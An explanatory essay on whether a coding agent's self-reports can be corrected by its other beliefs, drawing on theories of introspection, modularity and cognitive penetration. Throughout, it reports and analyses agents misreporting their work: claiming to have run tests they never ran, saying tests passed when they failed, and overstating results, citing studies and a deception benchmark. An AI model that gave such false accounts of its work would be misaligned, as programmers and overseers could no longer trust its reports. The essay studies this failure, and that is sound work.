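# Whether an AI system's self-monitoring reports can be corrected by its other beliefs

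## What a self-monitoring report is and what it means to correct one

A self-monitoring report is a representation or statement that a system produces of its own states or behaviour. People make such reports often ("I'm getting tired", "I locked the door"), and many AI systems do too, in messages about how confident they are, which steps they took and whether they finished. Such a report can be wrong, and the system may hold information that contradicts it. Whether that information can change the report is a separate question from whether it should, since the report may be right and the contradicting information wrong.

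The example used throughout is a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. The programmer asks it to repair a date-parsing function and check the repair with the project's tests. The agent edits the function, and something inside it then produces the report "I ran the tests". The agent has also read a log of every command from the session, which contains edits and file listings but no test run, and it believes the log. The *monitor* is whatever part or process of the agent produced the report. This definition does not assume that today's systems have a separate part for the job. The *target state* is what the report is about, here whether the agent ran the tests. The agent's *other beliefs* are the information it holds and uses in reasoning that does not come from the monitor, such as what it learned from the log.

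Programmers encounter this situation in practice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) annotated 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Of 339 claims that agents withdrew when challenged, only 13 misstated which actions had taken place or what they changed, while 21 misstated the result of a check and 235 overstated what the work had achieved. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions and classed 22.58% of the breakdowns that drew a developer's objection as inaccurate self-reporting, including claims that tests had passed when the next turn showed they had not. Some agents do far better on the specific point in the example. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, and the two whose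 commands could be read ran the test suite before their final message in 288 of 288 steps.

An outside observer can check such a claim mechanically. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares each agent's final message with its command log and counts, among other things, the runs in which the agent claims that tests passed but ran none. The agent in the example has the same log, and the question is whether the log affects its report.

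### A loose definition of introspection

Philosophers usually discuss a system's knowledge of itself under the heading of introspection. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, define it as any process through which a system "represents its own current mental states", provided that the system can use the information to control its behaviour as it goes along. The definition sets three conditions:

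- **Target.** The process concerns states that the system is in now, including dormant ones such as a stored memory. It need not represent them *as* mental states.
- **Representation.** The process produces a representation of those states, in whatever format.
- **Function.** The information is available for steering current behaviour, even if the system never uses it. A person who notices a strong temptation to start an argument can leave the room.

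This definition doesn't require consciousness, a first-person point of view or special access to one's own mind. A system that infers its own states from its behaviour, much as it would infer a stranger's, still qualifies. Kammerer and Frankish chose a broad definition because a more demanding one might carry human-centred assumptions into the study of animals and machines. Their definition also lets them treat whether a system's other beliefs can correct its self-monitoring reports as a design choice. An introspective device could be flexible, with inner workings that respond to the system's beliefs, desires and intentions, or inflexible, like the visual mechanisms that sustain an illusion even in someone who knows it is one (a case of what philosophers call informational encapsulation).

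Critics think the definition admits too much. Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, parodies it with "bistrospection", which means representing local restaurants in order to control behaviour and picks out no natural class of processes. He would limit introspection to conscious states and to processes distinct from those we use on other people. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects that the liberal account describes functional self-monitoring, which many systems do without introspecting.

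A narrower dispute is about when a self-report by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, counts as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the internal state it describes. (They avoid the term "mental state" because it could imply consciousness.) By this standard they reject a Gemini model's account of writing a poem, which included reading the poem aloud several times, because the model could not have done so. They accept its correct estimate that its "temperature", a setting for how random its word choices are, was low. But the model inferred this from its own text, and *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that an outside reader could have done the same. It argues that introspection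 requires privileged access, meaning that the system has information about its own states that an observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also sets a stricter standard than Comșa and Shanahan's. It requires that the state influence the report without passing through text the model has already produced, and that the model register the state before or while putting it into words.

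The loose definition is the better starting point for the question of correction. An agent that revises its report after reading a log is using public information, so a definition that required privileged access would exclude the case from the start. Privileged access matters again when judging how strong a report is as evidence. The running example does strain even the loose definition, because "I ran the tests" describes a past action rather than a current state. "I am confident that the repair works" would fit better. The term "self-monitoring report" is preferable because it covers both. Using it also concedes most of Zakharova's point, since it does not imply that the system introspects in any richer sense.

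### What happens inside a language model

A language model takes in text, its *context*, as a sequence of words or pieces of words called *tokens*. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of computations called *layers* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*. At each layer, the model can bring in information from earlier tokens. It uses the last layer's output at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks a likely one, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

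Information in this arrangement flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. A result that first appears in a high layer can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it out, which adds it to the context. This is one reason *written reasoning*, the intermediate steps that many models produce before an answer, can change the answer.

Training sets the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts the weights, for instance to make the model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. An experimenter can therefore give a model a piece of information by putting it in the context as text, altering the activations directly, or changing the weights.

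An agent is a language model plus ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, carries out the commands it writes and feeds the results back. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness. When the agent in the example "reads the log", the harness places the log's text in the model's context and the model processes that text.

### What "belief" means here

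For the purposes of correction, whether a state is a belief depends on what it does in the system, so a system can process a log without believing it. According to Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, a belief should serve as an unconditional premise in further reasoning and should guide action, whereas an agent draws the consequences of a working hypothesis only conditionally, to decide what to check next. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for other representations, such as imaginings. This helps distinguish a belief that the tests were run from a plan to run them, which also represents the tests as run. Herrmann and Levinstein look for belief inside the model, in representations that are accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used in producing the output.

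If the agent declines to mark the repair as verified, schedules a test run, and answers "no" when someone asks whether the change is safe to release, then it believes that no test ran. A single statement that no test ran would be weak evidence of that belief.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models have states that play this role. They gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions on each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, this number correctly ordered the held-out answers in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons; for weak models it did much worse. Beliefs also changed during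 reasoning. In the two models tested for this, about half the variation in the probability a model stated for the same case was associated with the reasoning it had written beforehand. None of the cases concerned the model itself. This matters little for what the agent learns from a log, which is a record like any other, but more for its beliefs about its own confidence.

Some authors doubt that the word "belief" applies to AI systems at all. One argument is that a language model only predicts sequences and so knows nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a process's goal does not determine how the process achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, they note, yet humans track the truth in many matters. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises a more specific worry, that rich internal representations may not play the right part in producing behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025)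 finds that many theories of belief would count agents built on language models as having beliefs, but grants that a psychofunctionalist, who defines belief by its role in human psychology as science describes it, may disagree. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still decline to use the word. Such a reader can replace "believes" with "uses as a premise" below without changing the problem of correction.

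### Where a correction can take hold

Suppose the agent has been planning its work on the assumption that its report is true, and it now reads the log. A correction could occur in any of three places.

The correction could change the monitor itself. The process that produced "I ran the tests" now produces "I did not run the tests", and would do so again if queried again.

A correction could change only what the agent believes. The monitor still produces the report "I ran the tests", but the agent stops relying on it, much as someone who has measured the lines in a visual illusion still sees them as unequal but relies on the measurement. The agent treats the repair as untested and tells the programmer that it is.

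A correction could also change only the statement. The message to the programmer now reads "I did not run the tests", but the agent still plans as if they ran, so it files the repair as verified and moves on to the next task. In a different case, the agent had been relying on the log all along while its message said the tests had run. Changing the statement then brings it into line with a belief that was already correct. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, assumes something like this second case in its judging instructions, which class a claim to have run a check as "knowingly unsupported" if the record shows no such run. That rule is sensible for policing messages, but it can misdiagnose the fault, because the monitor may have produced the claim without any part of the system having compared it with the log.

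All three corrections can produce the same sentence, so it is hard to tell from a conversation which one occurred. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user objected. A withdrawal changes the statement, but doesn't by itself show whether the belief or the monitor changed. The agent's next actions are more informative. In one case, a report gave the number of pending to-do items as 14, up from 6, and the user asked how that had happened. The agent listed the directory, counted ten, and corrected the figure in the project's status file. It acted on the new number, so its belief had apparently changed along with its statement, but the exchange doesn't show whether the monitor changed. Agolli proposes an experiment to separate a changed self-assessment from a changed report, because a model may learn to report approval of its work while it can still locate the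 error when asked another way. Evidence from inside models also suggests that self-assessment and report can differ. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) concludes that a model processes information about its internal state, and regulates how far a report expresses it, before it generates an answer.

The conflict in the example can also disappear without any correction of the report, if the agent reads the log and then runs the tests. "I ran the tests" is now true because the target state has changed to fit it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository. When the user pointed out that the request still showed conflicts, the agent eventually found the mistake and pushed to the right place, and "Done" would then have been accurate. This outcome does not show that a belief can alter a report, though a programmer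 may well prefer it to an honest admission.

A change in an inner state can be hard to distinguish from a correction to the report about it. Telling a model that its answer is doubtful may lower its confidence, and a later report of low confidence would then accurately describe the new state. Researchers testing correction therefore have to vary the system's beliefs while holding the reported state fixed or measuring it separately.

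## Informational encapsulation and how to recognise it

Suppose the agent reads the log and believes it, but the monitor still reports "I ran the tests". The monitor may be unable to use anything the agent has learned. Philosophers and psychologists call this *informational encapsulation*, and have studied it mostly in perception. A *module*, or specialised part of a system, is encapsulated if it cannot use what the rest of the system believes while it computes its output.

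### Fodor's modules and the Müller-Lyer illusion

The idea of informational encapsulation comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) introduces it by comparing perception with reflexes. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you will blink, even if you are certain the friend would never hurt you. A blink involves no inference, and your beliefs don't affect it. Perception does involve inference, because the light that reaches the eye is compatible with many arrangements of objects, and the perceptual system has to narrow them down. Early cognitive psychologists concluded that perception must have access to everything the perceiver knows. Fodor thinks this was hasty, because although inferences need premises, a module could have its own limited stock of them.

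A module in this sense is like a special-purpose computer with a private database. It uses only its current input and that database, and it cannot access at least some of the information in the wider system. A language module might contain a grammar and a dictionary but no information about whether the speaker is honest. According to Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), modularity comes in degrees, and encapsulation is perhaps its most important aspect.

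The standard evidence for encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads that splay outwards. The second line looks longer. Someone who measures the lines will believe they are equal, but they will still look unequal. The measurement corrects the viewer's belief but not the visual module's output. Similarly, an agent might stop relying on its monitor while the monitor kept producing "I ran the tests".

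The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defines a closely related property in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* He calls a system *cognitively penetrable* if a person's goals and beliefs affect what it computes in a "semantically coherent" way, so that the change bears some logical relation to what the person knows. Solving a crossword is penetrable, since a new fact changes the solver's answers in ways that make sense given the fact. Pylyshyn claims impenetrability only for *early vision*, the stage that works out the shapes and surfaces in a scene. Beliefs can act before that stage, by directing attention, and after it, when the viewer identifies what is there.

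Encapsulation is a slightly stricter property than impenetrability, which means being closed to beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) notes that an encapsulated system is also impenetrable, but that an impenetrable one may take in information from other specialised systems. For example, people who are played the syllable "ba" while watching a mouth say "ga" hear "da". Vision affects what they hear, but this doesn't show that beliefs do. A self-monitor could similarly receive a signal from the terminal whenever a command finishes and still be closed to the agent's beliefs about the session. Closure to beliefs is the property that matters for whether those beliefs can correct the monitor's reports.

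### Four properties that resemble encapsulation

Encapsulation restricts what information gets into a process. A separate restriction prevents the rest of the system from accessing the process's intermediate steps. Listeners are aware of what a sentence means but not of how they worked it out from the sounds. Similarly, an agent might be unable to say how its monitor arrived at "I ran the tests", even if the monitor had used the log.

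A process can have a narrow subject matter without being encapsulated. Encapsulation limits the information a process can use to answer its questions, not the range of questions it answers. In Pylyshyn's example, deciding whether a person in view is Ms Jones is a narrow question, but the answer may depend on anything the viewer knows about her, including her habits and whereabouts. A monitor that reported only on test runs could likewise draw on any of the system's other beliefs.

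Slowness to relearn is easier to confuse with encapsulation, because both leave a report unchanged in the face of contrary evidence. Pylyshyn contrasts illusions with stubbornness. Stubborn people take in the evidence but give it too little weight, so more or better evidence may eventually move them, whereas measuring the Müller-Lyer lines again does not change how they look. An experimenter would therefore need more than one log, and would have to try stronger evidence, to tell a monitor that is slow to relearn from an encapsulated one. An encapsulated process can also change with experience. Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion varies across cultures, and some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McCauley and Henrich think childhood experience may shape this part of vision, but they add that the findings do not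 show that a belief can change how the lines look at a given moment.

Lack of voluntary control is also different from encapsulation. English speakers cannot choose to hear spoken English as mere noise, but an involuntary process may still use a lot of information. In one experiment, a cough replaced the first sound of a word in the sentence "The *eel is on the axle". Listeners heard "wheel", and when the last word was "orange" they heard "peel". The rest of the sentence determined which word they heard, although they did not choose it. Conversely, Kammerer and Frankish describe a system that controls when it introspects and which states it examines, but cannot influence how the process works. An agent could request a status report from its monitor at any time and still be unable to correct it.

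### Where encapsulation fits among introspective devices

The contrast between flexible and inflexible devices is one of three dimensions along which, according to Kammerer and Frankish, introspective devices could vary:

- **Direct or indirect.** This is the closeness of the link between a state and the representation of it. A mercury thermometer represents temperature directly, and a weather app on a phone does so through many intermediate steps.
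- **Conceptual or nonconceptual.** The output may resemble a belief, with parts that can recombine, or a sensation.
- **Inflexible or flexible.** The wider system may or may not be able to change how the device works.

Encapsulation belongs at the inflexible end of the third dimension and leaves the other two open. Kammerer and Frankish imagine creatures that cannot detect their own emotions directly. An unconscious process picks up their raised voices, their rapid gestures and the frightened reactions of others, and makes them literally see red when they are angry. This device is indirect, nonconceptual and inflexible. The report "I ran the tests" is conceptual, and a monitor could produce it directly from a record of commands or indirectly by guessing from the edited files. Either kind of monitor could be encapsulated. (Kammerer has argued elsewhere that human introspection is itself a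 module.)

Even after the monitor has produced a belief-like report, that report could be cut off from inference with the system's other beliefs. Kammerer and Frankish include this possibility under the conceptual dimension, though they accept that it could be a separate dimension. An agent in this condition might believe both "I ran the tests" and "no test ran" without ever connecting them. It would be worse off than someone viewing the Müller-Lyer illusion, who knows about the conflict and relies on the ruler.

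In *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, Dołęga points out that flexibility can mean the ability to aim introspection at different states or the ability to modify the process. He applies the distinction to a small working monitor that Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans described in 2010. One neural network learns a task, such as detecting a faint stimulus. A second network compares the first network's inputs with its outputs and places a high or low bet on whether the answer is right. The connections between them are fixed, and changing the task requires retraining. This monitor is encapsulated by construction, so the information that the screen was faulty on a particular trial could not affect the bet unless it showed up in the task network's inputs or outputs.

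### A test that holds the state fixed

In most systems, nobody can identify encapsulation from a wiring diagram, so detecting it takes an experiment. Macpherson (2012), in *Cognitive Penetration of Colour Experience*, gives a precise test for perception, which asks whether a difference in belief could still produce a difference in experience when the stimulus, the condition of the sense organ and the focus of attention stay the same. To count as cognitive penetration, the difference in experience must also be intelligible in light of the belief. The equivalent test for self-monitoring is to hold the target state and the monitor's input fixed, vary a relevant belief, and see whether the monitor's output changes.

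An experimenter could pause the coding agent's session after the repair and make two copies of the agent. Both have edited the same function and run no tests. One copy reads the true log, while the other reads a doctored log of the same length that includes a test run. The experimenter then records each copy's monitor output before either can run anything. If the copy with the true log reports "I did not run the tests" and the copy with the doctored log reports "I ran the tests", the agent's beliefs penetrate the monitor. If both report "I ran the tests", the monitor appears to be encapsulated from the agent's belief about the tests, provided each copy's other decisions show that it believed its log.

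The experimenter has to define the monitor's input beforehand. If "input" covered everything the monitor consulted, every process would be encapsulated by definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out for modules generally. The input is easy to define for a separate component that receives only a stream of command events, but much harder to define if the same network reads the log and writes the report.

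Fodor sets three conditions for a genuine counterexample to encapsulation, and all three apply to an AI system's self-monitor. First, the information must come from outside the module's own database. A monitor might have a built-in assumption that agents usually test their repairs, and relying on that assumption would not count as penetration. Second, the information must affect the module's ordinary process. If the command record is corrupted and the agent works out from the log what it probably did, the log has influenced a substitute for the monitor rather than the monitor itself. Third, the belief must change the module's output and not merely a later decision about what to report.

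Signal detection theory, which Dołęga examines as a model of introspection, makes this last condition more exact. In this model, a state produces an internal response of varying strength, and the system reports the state when the response exceeds a threshold, the *criterion*. Suppose that a monitor's responses average 0 when no test ran and 1.5 when one did, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. With the criterion at 0.75, the monitor reports a test in 77% of sessions where one ran and 23% of sessions where none did. If the agent then learns that agents often overstate their work, and the criterion rises to 1.5 as a result, these rates fall to 50% and 7%. The monitor makes fewer false reports but also fewer true ones, and its responses distinguish the two kinds of session no better than before.

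Fodor does not count a shift of criterion as penetration. An experimenter can detect this kind of general caution by including sessions in which the tests did run. A log that raised the criterion in sessions without tests and lowered it in sessions with them would be harder to classify, because it would make the reports more accurate. It would have penetrated the monitor only if the threshold was part of the monitor, rather than part of a later stage that determines what is reported.

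A negative result covers only the beliefs that the experimenter varied. Macpherson argues that the Müller-Lyer illusion does not prove that no belief could change the experience just because one belief fails to. The philosopher Peter Carruthers separates processes that can use no outside information from those that can use some but not all of it. The illusion establishes only that a process cannot use all outside information. A positive result can be more decisive, since if changing a single belief changes the output while everything else is fixed, the process can use some outside information.

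### Hard cases

A belief may change a report by changing what the monitor receives. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception*, give the trivial example of closing your eyes because you want to see darkness. Your desire changes the input to vision but not the processing. Less obviously, a fearful expression widens the eyes and a disgusted one narrows them, which changes the light that gets in. Suppose the log prompts the agent to send the monitor a part of the session that the monitor had not covered, and the monitor then produces a correct report. The programmer has the report they wanted, but the monitor is as encapsulated as before. Shifts of attention that involve no movement are harder to classify, which is why Macpherson's test also holds the focus of attention fixed.

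Beliefs can also change the state being reported, as when a model's confidence falls because someone has called its answer doubtful. Similarly, many researchers have held that pain is not modular because expectations seem to alter it, but an expectation of relief may reduce the pain itself and not just the report of it. Encapsulation is easier to assess in reports of past actions, because nothing the agent learns now can change whether it ran the tests an hour ago.

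A belief can also affect the output for reasons unrelated to its content. Macpherson imagines someone whose belief that an important exam is today causes stress, then a migraine, then flashing lights at the edge of vision. The belief causes the change in experience, but there is no intelligible connection between an exam date and flashing lights. A very long log might likewise disrupt a monitor through its length alone, which is why both copies of the agent are given logs of equal length.

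Retraining is the case most likely to make a monitor look less encapsulated than it is. Suppose developers spend months comparing an agent's reports with its logs and retrain its monitor until it gets test runs right. Their beliefs about the logs caused the improvement, and the content of those beliefs explains it. But within any one session, the new monitor may be as unable to use the log as the old one. Firestone and Scholl describe something similar in vision. When a picture can be divided into figure and background in more than one way, people tend to see a familiar shape, such as a woman's profile, as the figure. Turning the shape upside down removes the effect, even for viewers who know what the shape is, so the effect comes from past exposure rather than present knowledge. To find out whether a retrained monitor can use the log, an experimenter would need to test it in a session unlike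 those in its training data, with a log that contradicts its report.

### The dispute over human perception

Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about whether even human perception is encapsulated. The case against encapsulation goes back to the psychologist Jerome Bruner, whose 1947 paper on values and needs in perception inspired about 300 experiments within a decade. These experiments suggested that hungry people are more likely to see food, and that poor children overestimate the size of coins more than richer children do. Interest later revived, and Firestone and Scholl count more than 175 papers since 1995 that report similar effects, for example that a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper.

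Firestone and Scholl argue that none of this work provides compelling evidence of penetration. They think much of it confuses what people see with what they judge. In one experiment, people who threw a heavy ball at a target estimated the target to be farther away than people who threw a light one. The effort might have changed how the distance looked, or people might have judged the target to be farther because it was harder to hit. In a later experiment, researchers told participants to go by visual appearance alone, and the effect disappeared. Firestone and Scholl also point out that vision scientists can model processes such as motion perception very accurately without mentioning hunger, morality or language.

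Macpherson found impenetrability plausible until she considered Delk and Fillenbaum's 1965 experiment, in which beliefs about an object's typical colour seemed to affect the colour people saw. She argues that neither a change of judgement nor a shift of attention explains this result well. She proposes that the belief acts indirectly, by setting off a process like the one that produces mental images, which then alters the experience. A defender of modules could accept much of this. Clarke has proposed that imagery may change the input to a perceptual module without adding to its database, in which case beliefs would affect the experience and the module would remain encapsulated.

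*Predictive processing*, the theory that higher levels of the brain constantly predict the activity of lower ones and pass those predictions down, poses a more general challenge. The philosopher Andy Clark infers from it that the line between perception and cognition may be vanishing. Drayson replies that each level can influence the one directly below it without the top levels influencing the bottom ones.

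The two sides disagree less than they appear to. *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), a commentary on Pylyshyn, objects that early vision is only one component of perception and not the one that most knowledge-based theories are about. Pylyshyn accepts that vision as a whole is penetrable. Illusions persist, as Bruner also acknowledged, and this is good evidence that some perceptual outputs resist some firmly held beliefs. Whether beliefs ever influence the early stages of vision is still an open question. The heavy-ball experiments show how easily a changed judgement can be mistaken for a changed percept, which matters beyond vision. People can at least try to report only how things appear, but it is unclear whether instructing an AI agent to do the same would separate a monitor's output from the agent's considered view.

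### Why Fodor thought belief revision could not be modular

Fodor thought that some of the mind consists of encapsulated modules, but that the processes which settle what a person believes could not be encapsulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his two reasons. Belief revision is *isotropic*, meaning that anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else. Botany could bear on astronomy if someone found the connection. It is also *Quinean* (after W. V. Quine), meaning that support for a hypothesis depends partly on properties of the whole body of beliefs, such as how simple it is and how little the hypothesis would disturb it. An encapsulated process has access to only part of that body, so it can't draw on everything that might be relevant or judge a hypothesis by its fit with the whole.

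To decide whether the tests ran, the coding agent might consider the log, a known bug that makes the logging tool drop entries, the date on a results file, or the fact that the tests take ten minutes and the session lasted five. Nobody could list in advance everything that might matter. If Fodor is right, an unencapsulated process has to weigh the monitor's report against this evidence, even if an encapsulated one produced the report.

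Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, disagrees. He argues that because a finite mind cannot check every belief against every other, people revise their beliefs using encapsulated mechanisms and rules of thumb, which together approximate the open-ended process Fodor described. As a result, some beliefs become practically impossible to revise, which Stephens uses to explain certain delusions. The philosopher Richard Samuels weakens the argument from finite resources by pointing out that a process can have access to all of a system's information without searching through all of it. That leaves room for Fodor's view, but the practical difference may be small, because an agent that could check the date on the results file but never does will keep its false belief, as will one that cannot check. A ruler at least corrects the Müller-Lyer viewer's belief, but if Stephens is right, some self-monitoring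 reports might produce beliefs that no log could correct.

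## What theories of self-knowledge imply about correcting self-reports

Whether the log can correct the agent's report depends on what the monitor takes as input, and theories of self-knowledge differ on that. Philosophers and psychologists developed these theories to explain how people know their own beliefs, desires and experiences, so most of them fit "I believe that the tests ran" better than "I ran the tests". Each theory can still be used as a design for the agent's monitor.

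### Monitors that read the state directly

The philosopher David Armstrong, in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), described introspection as an inner sense, in which one part of the brain scans another. His main argument is that the scan and the scanned state are separate events connected only by cause and effect, so either could occur without the other. This makes a false self-report no more mysterious than a false perception. The agent's scanner might read an internal record of commands, and a fault in the scanner or the record could produce "I ran the tests". The log is not part of what it scans. Armstrong held that people who see through an illusion acquire only an inclination to believe it, which their other beliefs hold in check. Likewise, the log could stop the agent from believing the report, but the scanner would go on producing it. (If beliefs can penetrate perception after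 all, they might penetrate an inner sense too.)

Sydney Shoemaker argued against the view that introspection is a sense. If it were, a rational person could lack it and be "self-blind", able to discover their own beliefs only as an outsider would. He argued that no such person is possible, because anyone rational would avoid asserting "the tests ran, but I don't believe they did" and would generally speak and act like someone who knew their own beliefs. The objection is stronger for an agent's reports of its beliefs than for its reports of past commands, since being rational isn't enough to know what it typed an hour ago.

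Nichols and Stich (2004), in *Reading One's Own Mind*, defend a simpler *monitoring mechanism* that only detects one's own mental states. In a passage from their book *Mindreading* (2003), reprinted by MIT OpenCourseWare, the mechanism copies a belief, puts "I believe that" in front of the copy, and stores the result as a new belief. Their best argument is that self-monitoring and the understanding of other minds each seem able to be impaired without the other. Some people with autism can report their own thoughts despite having difficulty understanding other people's, while some people with schizophrenia, who experience their own thoughts or actions as someone else's, seem to show the reverse pattern.

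With this mechanism, the effect of the log depends on where the error lies. If the agent falsely believes that the tests ran, the mechanism accurately reports "I believe that the tests ran". When the log leads the agent to revise that belief, the next report is "I believe that no test ran", because the belief being copied has changed. If the agent already believes the log but the mechanism miscopies that belief, the log cannot correct the report, because the mechanism uses only the belief it is copying. The faulty copy joins the agent's other beliefs, where only ordinary reasoning could expose the conflict. Critics such as Alvin Goldman object that copying explains how a belief's content gets into the report, but not how the mechanism registers that the state is a belief rather than a desire. Nichols and Stich allow for separate parallel mechanisms for different kinds of state, which makes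 the theory less simple than it first appears.

### Monitors that draw on other information

Paul Churchland argued in 1979 that people's observations of their own minds depend on theory, as scientific observations do. The best support for this is that musicians learn to hear the separate notes in a chord that other listeners hear as a single sound. Churchland thought that people with a better theory of the mind could likewise learn to make finer distinctions among their own states. Suppose a repair leaves an internal trace that an agent has learned to classify as a test run. With a better theory of its own workings, the agent might classify the same trace as a syntax check. One log would be unlikely to change the classification, but many logs might, and the improvement would carry over to later sessions. Fodor replied that learning a theory does not in itself change how things look. As with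 any retrained monitor, better classification would not show that the agent's present beliefs could affect the report.

Peter Carruthers, in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), proposes that people understand themselves with the same mind-reading module they use on others. The module has only sensory information to interpret, which in one's own case includes inner speech and mental images. His best evidence is that people misinterpret themselves without noticing. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the rightmost pair. The shoppers said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position.

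While the agent is reading the log, a module of this kind receives the log as evidence and can produce the report "I did not run the tests". By the test for penetration, this is a change of input rather than an effect of belief. The module has no direct access to what the agent has stored, so a stored belief can affect the report only by prompting something the module can receive, such as a sentence in inner speech. The main objection is that if one module read both other people's minds and one's own, people who struggle to read other people's minds should struggle equally to read their own. Nichols and Stich cite evidence from autism against this prediction, but Carruthers disputes that autistic people can read their own minds normally.

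Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), argues that people find out what they believe by considering the world. Someone who wants to know whether they believe it will rain thinks about the weather. Byrne's rule is "if p, believe that you believe that p". Following the rule requires believing p, so the resulting self-description is correct even when p is false. If an agent that followed it were asked "Do you believe that the tests ran?", it would weigh all its evidence about the tests, including the log, and answer "no". But considering a question can create a belief instead of revealing one, so the agent's answer may show what it believes now without showing what it believed when it wrote "I ran the tests".

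Alison Gopnik's and Daniel Dennett's views leave self-reports even more open to correction. Gopnik argues that self-knowledge comes from a general theory of mind that children build from evidence, and that it feels direct only because adults are expert at applying the theory. Dennett describes much of what people call introspection as impromptu theorising. On either view, a good self-interpreter would use the log as further evidence. Gopnik's best argument comes from an experiment she ran with Janet Astington, in which children opened a sweets box and found pencils inside. Many three-year-olds then said they had thought all along that it contained pencils, and children who were wrong about their own earlier beliefs also tended to be wrong about what someone else would think.

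These children also show a danger of open self-interpretation. They had expected sweets, but what they had just learned led them to misreport that earlier belief. An agent that interpreted itself this freely would accept a doctored log as readily as a genuine one. A common objection to the theory is that people lying still in a silent room can often report what they are thinking, although they seem to have very little evidence to interpret.

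An experimenter could tell some of these designs apart by asking for the report with the log in view and again after removing it, provided the agent still believed what it had read. Armstrong's scanner should report a test run both times. Carruthers's module could be right with the log in view and wrong again once it was removed. A self-interpreter of Gopnik's kind should be right both times.

### Kammerer's encapsulated theory of mind

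François Kammerer's account of how people introspect experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain, implies the strictest limit on correction. Philosophers call these states *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in them. Kammerer is an *illusionist*, meaning he thinks that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. In *The illusion of conscious experience* (2019), he tries to explain why people find this so hard even to contemplate. Most people can make no sense of the idea that they only seem to be having an experience of red. By contrast, viewers of the Müller-Lyer illusion readily accept that their eyes mislead them, and even someone certain of having two hands can imagine hallucinating them.

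His explanation is that people introspect with an innate theory of mind, a module they also use to understand others. It works below the level of conscious thought, so people cannot simply read off its principles. The argument runs as follows:

1. To introspect an experience is to apply a concept of experience that the module supplies.
2. According to that concept, an experience is an inner state that makes something appear to a person. It does so by resembling that thing more closely than any other inner state the person could be in.
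3. Suppose it appears to Julie that she is having an experience of a red rose. By premise 2, she must be in the inner state that most closely resembles an experience of a red rose.
4. Nothing resembles an experience of a red rose more closely than an experience of a red rose.
5. Therefore, according to the module's theory, if it appears to Julie that she is having the experience, she is having it.
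6. The module is encapsulated, so what Julie believes does not change how it works.
7. Therefore, even if Julie becomes convinced that experiences do not exist, it will go on seeming to her that she has them.

Premise 2 condenses four principles: things can appear to people correctly or incorrectly, they appear through inner states that people undergo passively, resemblance determines what appears, and people classify experiences by what those experiences make appear. These principles allow for ordinary illusions, because a person can be in the state that resembles a red rose when no rose is there. The principles rule out error only when the thing that appears is itself an experience. By the same reasoning, the module's theory implies that anyone who has an experience also appears to themselves to have it.

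The argument has two parts, and either could hold without the other. Steps 1 to 5 explain why a mistake about one's own experience seems impossible, and they would work even if the theory of mind were open to revision. Encapsulation explains why that impression persists. If the module were encapsulated but had a more modest theory, its reports would persist, but people could easily recognise them as false, as they do with visual illusions. Reports based on a theory that implied infallibility but was not encapsulated would seem beyond doubt until people learned a better theory. Churchland also thought that theory shapes introspection but, unlike Kammerer, thought that people could replace the theory.

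Kammerer defines "seeming" functionally. Something seems true to a person when she is momentarily disposed to believe it and her other beliefs cannot remove that disposition. In this sense, it can seem to Julie that she has an experience when she has none. This answers the objection that illusionism is incoherent because something has to seem a certain way to someone. Julie's report may still be useful, because illusionists can accept that "I'm in pain" reliably tracks an important brain state and is wrong only in describing that state as phenomenal.

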